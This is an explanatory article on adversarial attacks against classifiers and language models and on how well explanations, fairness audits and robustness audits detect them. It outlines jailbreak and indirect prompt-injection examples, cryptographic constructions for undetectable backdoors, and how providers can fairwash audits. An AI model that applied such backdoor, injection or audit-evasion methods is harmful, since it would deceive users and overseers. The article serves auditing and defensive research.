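# Adversarial manipulation of deployed AI models, and how well explanations and audits detect it

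## How models are manipulated and what an auditor can examine

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. Two kinds of model matter here. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to a category. A language model takes text and produces more text. It drives chatbots and agents, which are programs that let the model choose actions such as opening a web page or running code. Both classifiers and language models learn from examples, through a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Engineers don't write down the resulting rules, so an auditor can't simply read them, and tampering with the data or the inputs may leave nothing that looks like a fault in a program.

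An auditor is anyone outside the development team who tries to establish what a deployed model does, such as a regulator, a hired firm or an academic. Explanation methods give the auditor reasons for a single output. Fairness audits compare how a model treats different groups of people, and robustness audits attack the model and count how often the attack works. How much manipulation these tools reveal depends a good deal on who manipulates the model.

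### Two adversaries

The adversary can be an outsider or the company that runs the model. An outsider attacks the model, for example to get a message past a spam filter or to make a chatbot break its rules. The company is then the victim and has good reason to help an auditor find the weakness. When the company is the adversary, it may want the auditor to believe that its model is fairer or safer than it is. Making an unfair model look fair through misleading explanations, data or answers is usually called fairwashing.

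*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, uses notation that shows how an outsider's attack differs from a provider's. Let f(x) be the output of model f on input x. The outsider typically replaces x with a nearly identical x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x). A provider can instead replace f with another model f′ that gives almost the same outputs on the data at hand but a different explanation of them. The outsider's change produces a wrong decision that somebody may notice, while the provider's swap changes only what the auditor believes about the decisions.

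A provider also has practical advantages. It often picks the cases that the auditor sees, usually runs the machine that answers the auditor's queries, and tends to know when an audit is under way. A firm that builds its product on another firm's model can be both the supplier's victim and the provider under audit, since it may pass on a flaw that the supplier planted.

### Five attacks, by what the attacker controls and when

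The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard catalogue of attacks by outsiders, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by several criteria, but two are enough here: the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and what the attacker controls at that stage.

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give the wrong output. The attacker acts after training and controls only the input. For example, if a phone sorts photos by animal, a speckle too faint for its owner to notice could make it file a picture of a cat under dogs. Attackers can also alter physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which black and white stickers on road signs misled a sign classifier.

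In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns, and needs no access to the finished model. If enough contributors to a public collection of plant photographs label daisies as dandelions, an app that learns from the collection will misidentify daisies for every user. Crude poisoning like this lowers the model's accuracy, so ordinary performance figures usually reveal it. Poisoning that targets a few chosen cases is much harder to detect because it barely changes average accuracy. Developers of large models increase the risk of poisoning when they gather training data from across the web, because they don't control the pages or the people who edit them.

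A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a bird classifier might name every species correctly, except that it labels any picture with a small yellow square in the corner "penguin". An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data must be able to alter both the training data and, later, the input. Backdoors can also come from tampered training code or a ready-made model from a careless or dishonest supplier. They are hard for an auditor to detect because the model remains accurate on clean pictures, so a test set without yellow squares won't reveal the backdoor.

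Two further attacks arose with language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user controls only the prompt. For example, a pupil might get a homework assistant to hand over finished answers, which it would otherwise refuse to do, by presenting the request as a scene in a school play. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. Training to refuse can conflict with training to follow instructions, and a prompt can exploit that conflict. Refusal training also covers a narrower range of phrasings than the model can understand, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form but not refuse it.

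Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, making the model act against the intent of its user or operator. The attacker here is a third party who controls a document, an email or a web page. For example, a recipe page might contain an instruction for any AI summariser to end with a remark about pineapples. A reader who asks for a summary then gets the remark without knowing where it came from. This weakness is part of the systems' design, since instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Usage of the term varies. Vassilev and colleagues call the pineapple case *indirect* prompt injection, and reserve *direct* prompt injection for users who override the operator's instructions themselves.

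### A linear classifier, worked through

Why should a change too small to see alter a model's output at all? The simplest case is a linear classifier, and there the answer is arithmetic. Such a classifier multiplies each input number xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products and a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one answer and a negative score the other. Now let an attacker change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to shift every input by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every product then grows by ε|wⱼ|, so none of the changes cancel, and the score moves by

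ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε × m × n. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each between 0 and 1, has 10,000 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file, the score moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, a shift from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

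Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and with weights all of size 0.01 the typical change is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. An auditor who tested this classifier with random noise would find almost nothing wrong with it.

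The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The shift, with an ε of 0.25, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change was visible, but people could still read the digits easily. The paper then extended the method to neural networks by replacing the sign of the weight with the sign of the gradient, the local slope of the training error with respect to each input. A network trained on the ten handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

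From this they concluded that deep networks fail because the networks behave too much like linear models. That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly on a common type of network, which consists of many linear pieces joined together, by tracing the pieces along the line from an input to its altered version. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the linear explanation were right. The formula explains linear classifiers exactly, but for deep networks it only provides an effective attack that takes little computation, and the cause of their failure remains open to dispute.

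### How explanation methods compute their scores

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, computed after training without changing the model. The most common type is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. An auditor needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model actually relies on. Four explanation methods recur in the research on manipulation, and how each is computed determines where it can be manipulated.

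A gradient map is the quickest explanation to compute. The auditor picks one output, such as the classifier's score for "dog", and runs a backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses. This gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, the explanation is g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x). The computation uses only the real input. However, a derivative describes only a tiny change, so the map can miss a feature that matters. For example, suppose a model has a single input, and its output equals that input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an input of 2, the derivative is zero, so the map assigns no importance to the model's only feature.

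Integrated Gradients deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information; for images it is often plain black. The method blends the baseline into the real input in small steps, takes the gradient at each blend, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance between the feature's baseline value x̄ᵢ and its real value xᵢ:

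scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from x̄ to x

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in output between the baseline and the input. For any network with usable gradients, the scores add up to the change in output, apart from a small error from taking finite steps. The scores also depend on which baseline the auditor chooses. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its blackness determined the model's output.

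LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does without gradients altogether. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build the explanation from the model's answers to altered copies of the input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts missing. A missing word drops out; a missing patch turns grey.
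3. Query the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near neighbours count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts were present, and restrict it to a small number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop; explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes. They also showed that the method can reveal flaws nobody planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's scores indicated that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

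LIME's procedure creates two weaknesses. First, the parts it scores may be the wrong ones. A model that labels every sepia-toned image "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, which no selection of patches can express. Second, the scores depend on random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty in the scores that users should not overlook. An auditor can at least repeat the procedure with fresh samples and report how much the scores vary.

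SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output when no features are known. They then reveal the features of the case one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the average output. For a non-linear model, the credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders.

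A loan model with two features shows the bookkeeping. Suppose its output is the probability of approval, and these are the averages for one applicant:

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Debt only | 0.4 |
| Income and debt | 0.9 |

If income comes first, it earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and debt earns the remaining 0.4. If debt comes first, it earns 0.1 and income earns 0.5. The averages are 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt. Together they make 0.6, the distance from the base value of 0.3 to the output of 0.9. For many features the same calculation has a closed form. With F the set of all features, and f(S) the average output when the features in S have their real values, the score of feature i is

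φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Twenty features already give more than a million sets. Practical versions therefore sample, or fit a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that a complete fit gives these same scores.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive scoring rule with three properties. The scores and the base value sum to the model's output. An absent feature scores zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score does not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, but it does not determine what absence should mean. In practice, most versions fill in the absent features with values from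 other records, as if the features were independent of one another. A 19-year-old applicant may then be given a pensioner's employment history. The model's behaviour on such improbable combinations affects the score, and experiments that make explanations misleading exploit this.

The methods give closely related results on a linear classifier. The gradient with respect to xⱼ is the weight wⱼ, whatever the input. Integrated Gradients gives wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its baseline, and SHAP, for independent features, gives wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its average. LIME also gives wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and a reference value if it keeps all the features and replaces missing ones with fixed reference values. On a real network, the methods differ because the network is nonlinear and because they represent missing features differently.

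In the same example, attributions would do little to reveal the attack. The adversarial shift moved the score by 2, but that change was spread across 10,000 pixels, an average of 0.0002 each. With Integrated Gradients or SHAP, each pixel's attribution would change by about that much, so no pixel would stand out. The gradient map would be identical before and after the attack.

### What access the methods need

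Black-box access allows only queries and answers, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal states. Vassilev and colleagues define these levels for attackers, and their white-box attacker also knows the training data and any defences. They place grey-box attackers between the two. These attackers may know a model's architecture but not its weights, or its weights but not the training data. Some black-box interfaces return a confidence score with each answer, and others return only the answer, which gives an attacker less information.

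The same terms apply to auditors, but an auditor usually depends on the access the provider grants, while an attacker uses whatever access he can get. Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients need gradients, so in practice they require white-box access. LIME and the general form of SHAP need only outputs, so a black-box auditor can run them, although some faster versions of SHAP use the model's internals.

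Explanation methods also differ in whether they query the model on altered inputs. The gradient map does not, but Integrated Gradients evaluates the network on blends of the input and the baseline, LIME on copies of the input with parts missing, and SHAP on mixtures of the real case and other records. When an auditor sends these altered inputs through the provider's interface, they may look quite unlike the inputs real customers send, and the auditor has to trust that the same model serves those customers.

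### What fairness audits measure

Many fairness audits examine only a model's decisions, not explanations of them. The auditor runs the model on a set of cases, called the audit set, and compares how often each group receives the favourable decision. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and the disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. If a lender approves 30% of applicants in one group and 50% in the other, the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This ratio is well below the common threshold of 0.8, which comes from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US guidelines on selecting employees.

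The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. If it approves 1% of one group and 2% of another, the gap is only 0.01, which looks negligible, but the ratio is 0.5, meaning one group is approved at half the rate of the other. Neither measure depends on whether the decisions were right, so a model could pass both while approving the wrong people in each group.

A larger sample lets the auditor estimate the gap between groups more precisely. With 100 applicants from each group, observed rates of 30% and 50% are compatible with a true gap of about 7 to 33 percentage points, using a 95% margin of error. With 1,000 from each group, the range narrows to about 16 to 24 points. A larger sample does not help if the provider has chosen the cases. The auditor does not need access to the weights, but does need to know which group each person belongs to and to have an audit set that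 resembles the people the model really judges.

### What robustness audits measure

A robustness audit measures how often a model still gives the right output while someone attacks it within stated limits. The limit might be an ε of 0.02 per pixel for an image classifier, or a fixed number of prompts per forbidden request for a chatbot. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. This rate depends on the attack as well as the model. For a linear classifier, the shift described above is the worst possible within its limit, so the measured rate is the true worst-case rate. For a deep network, nobody normally knows the worst attack, so a low success rate may only mean that the auditor tried a weak one.

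Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt at a jailbreak independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Vassilev and colleagues note that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. An audit is particularly prone to this if it replays a static attack, which is one fixed before the defence was known, such as a stored list of prompts.

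Claims about defences also confuse detecting an attack with withstanding one, and an auditor should keep the two apart. Detecting an attack means recognising that something is wrong with an input or a model. The system can then refuse to answer, even if it cannot produce the right answer. Withstanding an attack means giving the right output anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early success in withstanding attacks. They trained a network for handwritten digits on altered images with their correct labels, and its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks that they trained on random noise instead still failed on 86% to 90% of the attacked images, as expected from the linear arithmetic. However, they measured the improvement against the same type of attack that they had used in training.

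To certify that no attack can succeed, an auditor must prove that no alteration within the stated limit changes the output. This is simple for the linear classifier, because the worst shift moves the score by 2. Any input whose score is above 2 or below −2 is therefore safe at that ε, and an input with a score of 1 is not. The proof is much harder for neural networks. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. A clear enough majority proves that no small alteration could have changed the result, but Vassilev and colleagues note that such certificates typically cover only some of the test inputs. Formal verification, which uses logic to check the network's calculations exhaustively, scales poorly to large networks.

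Certificates exist for poisoning too. A developer can split the training data into 100 portions, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Each added poisoned example lands in one portion, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the vote is 60 to 40, nine added examples cannot reverse it, but the guarantee does not cover a tenth. Any certificate of this kind covers only changes within its limit, so a proof about small shifts in brightness does not cover a sticker.

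### Kinds of evidence

Research on how well these tools detect manipulation uses several kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can establish whether any method could succeed under given assumptions, but it does not apply to real systems that violate them. Researchers often construct a counterexample instead, which is a single model or input on which a tool gives the wrong result. A counterexample shows that the tool is not always reliable, but it does not show how often the tool fails in ordinary use.

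To estimate that frequency, experimenters run planted-flaw tests, in which they put a known defect into a model and measure whether a method finds it. Because they know the right answer, they can count hits, misses and false alarms. The rates hold for the defects they planted. Flaws that arise on their own, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on header words, may be easier or harder to find.

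Only an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against a particular defence, tests whether that defence holds against an opponent who has studied it. A successful attack proves that the defence can be broken, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the defence is sound, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

The only evidence of what attackers and companies do outside the laboratory comes from records of deployed systems: incident reports, court and regulatory files, and audits of products in use. These records show that a manipulation has happened and sometimes what harm it caused. They are a poor guide to how common manipulation is, because they omit attacks that nobody noticed and cases where an auditor never realised that the provider had misled them.

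## What mathematical proofs say about detecting attacks and hidden triggers

Researchers have proved limits on finding backdoors, interpreting feature attributions and detecting adversarial inputs. They have also proved that one defence, randomised smoothing, protects against changes to an input up to a stated size. Fairness audits also have limits, which depend on how the audited company can cheat. Most of these results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest, so an auditor needs to know what each one covers.

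### A backdoor that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a bank could ever detect a backdoor in a loan model that it paid an outside firm to train. The model may be accurate on applications the bank held back from training, but the firm may still have kept a way to get any application approved by altering details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

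The simplest version of their backdoor is a checksum. The firm splits the input numbers into groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. It picks a secret pattern of odds and evens and adds a component to the network that takes over whenever an input matches the pattern. With 100 groups, the chance that a given input matches a randomly chosen pattern is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so tests on ordinary data will not trigger the backdoor. The firm can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. However, anyone can find the pattern by reading the network or by collecting enough triggered inputs.

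Digital signatures avoid part of this problem. A signature scheme has two keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message, and the public verification key lets anyone check a signature but does not help them make one. In the full construction, the firm treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added component outputs the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, the original model produces its usual output.

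The backdoored model and the original disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor with an efficient method for finding such an input through queries could therefore forge a signature, meaning produce a valid one without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists. The only cryptographic assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on it too. The argument also covers an auditor who has already seen other triggered inputs, since old signatures do not help anyone forge new ones.

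The proof applies only when the input has room for a signature, which typically takes several hundred bits. A photograph can easily hold one in the least significant digits of its pixel values, but a loan form may be too small if it has only ten fields, each with a limited set of plausible values.

An auditor with white-box access, who can read the network itself, may well notice that part of it verifies signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is not hidden from such an auditor. The auditor still could not demonstrate the backdoor, because the network contains only the verification key and nobody can extract a working trigger from it. But a regulator might reasonably ask why a loan model contains a signature checker.

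The proof against white-box auditors covers a much smaller class of models. These have a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so training adjusts only the layer on top. In the main example, random Fourier features, the hidden layer passes randomly weighted sums of the inputs through cosines. The firm runs the training algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but has a hidden periodic structure in one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the model's decision. Distinguishing the tampered weights from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider hard even for quantum computers. A second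 construction, for a single layer of ReLU units (the common type that outputs zero for negative sums), relies on the assumed hardness of a different problem.

This backdoor is undetectable in the weights but easy to copy, since the same vector triggers every input. Anyone who has one triggered input and its original can work out the vector. More importantly, the proof does not extend to deep networks in which every layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether white-box tools can find backdoors in large language models.

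The bank cannot rely on further training to remove the signature backdoor. Any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, so that it computes exactly the same function but every gradient with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent then leaves it unchanged, although the bank would have grounds for suspicion if it noticed that no weight had moved. The bank could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. That proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it costs the firm considerably more than the training itself. It helps only if the bank is renting computers. If the bank is paying for the firm's expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to check against.

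### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years later Goldwasser returned to the problem with an approach that does not rely on detection at all. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. For example, a program might be meant to add numbers modulo some large number but give wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user chooses a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. If each of the three calls has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly correct, even though the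 user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

A backdoored model resembles that program, except that somebody chose the inputs on which it goes wrong. Suppose the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get the answer for an input x*, the user picks two random points on a line through x*, reads the model's outputs there, and extends the line through those outputs to x*. The user repeats this with fresh points and takes the median. For example, if the true function is 2x + 1, outputs of 7 at x = 3 and 11 at x = 5 give an answer of 1 at x* = 0, even if the supplier has planted an output of 100 there.

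The difficult part of the proof is sampling two points on a line through x* so that each point, taken on its own, is uniformly random over the whole range of inputs. The attacker's choice of x* then does not affect the distribution of either point, and a model that is accurate on most inputs will probably be accurate at both. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n. Fitting a linear model from scratch would take at least on the order of n labelled examples.

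The method amplifies the model's errors. If the readings in the example are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, at 7.1 and 10.9, the answer becomes 1.4 instead of 1. With many input variables, random points tend to lie far from x*, so to be sure of an answer within δ, the user needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, getting an answer within one unit requires a model accurate to 1/20,000 of a unit. The supplier can still choose any answer within the margin of error. A refined version removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth of the error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, but it also needs some labelled data and assumes that the noise in the true answers is harmless.

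For yes/no inputs, another method rebuilds the whole model. It applies when the true labels are close to a weighted combination of a few strong parity patterns. A parity pattern records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Labels produced by a shallow decision tree meet this condition. A sufficiently accurate model must contain all the strong patterns, whatever else the supplier has done to it, so the user can find them by querying the suspect model and then estimate their weights afresh from clean data.

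Both methods guarantee that the result is essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted anything, which is weaker than guaranteeing that every answer is right. The user has to assume something about how the inputs are distributed and what kind of function the true labels follow. The model must also be accurate on average, but the user can check that with a random sample. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. If the labels have no structure, removing a backdoor through queries takes about as much data as learning the task from scratch, so the purchased model is no use.

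Photographs and English prose do not obviously fit these assumptions, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence for real-world models preliminary. Even where the method works, it protects the bank without showing whether the firm planted a backdoor, so it would not help a regulator who wanted to penalise the firm.

### What an attribution leaves open

A feature attribution can fail to reveal what a model does even when nobody has hidden anything. Take three models with a single input, and explain each at x = 1 using Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0:

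| Model | Score of the input | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| h(x) = 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of g is 3 − 4x, which averages 1 between 0 and 1, so g gets the same score as f. But at x = 1, the gradient of g is −1 and that of f is +1. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, a higher income would raise the credit score under f, lower it under g and leave it unchanged under h. The explanation would be the same in all three cases. SHAP gives the same scores when it uses the same baseline.

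Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite completeness as a reason to trust them.

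Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature varies within a small range around its present value. The sensitivity of the auditor's rule is the lowest probability with which it flags a falling model, and its specificity is the lowest probability with which it passes a rising one. By the theorem, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. A rule that flags every falling model at least 90% of the time must therefore also flag some rising models at least 90% of the time.

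The proof generalises the table. Completeness relates the scores to the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but doesn't constrain the model in between. One can therefore keep the model's behaviour fixed in a small range around the applicant's income and change it further away until the score takes any desired value. This means that a model whose output rises with income in that range can get the same score as one whose output falls. The argument requires a baseline at least partly outside the range and a class of models flexible enough to include the changed versions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the attributions do identify the behaviour.

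The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation in two ways. First, they prove that for a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in at least a quarter of cases, under a mild condition on the baseline. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured how each output actually changed when one feature moved up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both on whether raising a feature would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but the features were single pixels, which few auditors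 would ask about.

Some researchers have drawn the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measured outcome. They suggest testing the model directly instead. For example, an auditor can find out whether a higher income would help an applicant by raising the income and querying the model again. The gradient is also provably reliable for small enough changes. Direct queries need only black-box access, though the auditor still has to trust the provider's interface.

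*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a proof that standard attributions fail even on extremely simple functions when the inputs contain one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. It contrasts this result with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as being about complicated models with many linear pieces. That description understates the theorem's scope, because its counterexamples can be about as simple as the curves in the table.

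*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that applicants' incomes and their spending rise and fall together. One model may then rely mostly on income, and another, equally accurate, mostly on spending. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and spending first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A computer has checked the four-line core proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. This confirms the logic, but not that a given set of real models disagrees in this way. If real models do, a company could train several equally accurate ones and submit the one whose ranking looks most innocent, without falsifying anything.

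### Why strong detection claims are suspect

Spotting that someone has altered an input seems easier than classifying the altered input correctly, and many published defences therefore aim only to detect. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. His detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for a given photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the right label. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at ε/2:

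1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

Suppose ε is eight steps of brightness per pixel, and an attacker alters a photograph by up to four. The search covers everything within four steps of the altered photograph. It must succeed, because the original is in that range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different photograph first, but that photograph is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

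The search would take far too long on a real network for this classifier to be practical, but it can be used to check whether a detector's reported robustness is plausible. If a detector is robust on 90% of images at eight steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, then a classifier exists that is robust on 90% at four steps. The best result for a classifier at the time of Tramèr's analysis was about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

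The theorem alone does not refute such a claim, because a slow classifier might really be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to turn extra computing time into robustness. He also points to growing evidence that the limit was the amount of training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This judgement about the state of the field could change. The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at ε/2 into an equally slow detector robust at ε. Detectors that come with proofs fit the pattern well. One for CIFAR-10 had a provable error rate within 3% of what the reduction predicts from the best certified classifier.

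The reduction holds for any measure of distance, including the number of words changed in a text, as long as no alteration within the range changes the right answer. It applies only to detectors that claim to withstand every alteration in that range, which excludes filters that merely recognise known attack prompts and tools that inspect a model for backdoors. Where it applies, an auditor can look up the best robust classifier at half the claimed distance. If the detector would beat that classifier by a wide margin, the most likely explanation is that its developers tested it against weak attacks.

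### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large an alteration randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, can withstand. If s is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up, the answer cannot change within

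radius = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The radius is measured in Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

The proof is based on the worst network that fits the known answer probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies get answer A. Altering the input shifts the whole cloud of copies. A's share falls fastest if the boundary between the answers is flat and at right angles to the shift, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A shift of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 brings the centre to the boundary, where A's share has dropped to one half. Any smaller shift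 leaves A in the majority, and every other network that fits the same probabilities does at least as well. The theorem therefore assumes nothing about the network. No larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case network fits them and fails just beyond this radius.

In practice the user has to estimate pA from samples. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the user can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Using more copies gives more confidence but takes more computation for each input.

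A radius of 1.16 is not large. It allows a change of about nine steps of brightness in each of 1,000 pixels. The attack on the linear classifier, which shifted 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, has a length of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, so this certificate would not cover it. Larger radii require more noise or greater agreement among the copies, and Cohen and colleagues measured what that costs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

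| Radius | Images classified correctly with a certificate | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures date from 2019, when no other method could certify anything on photographs of that size.

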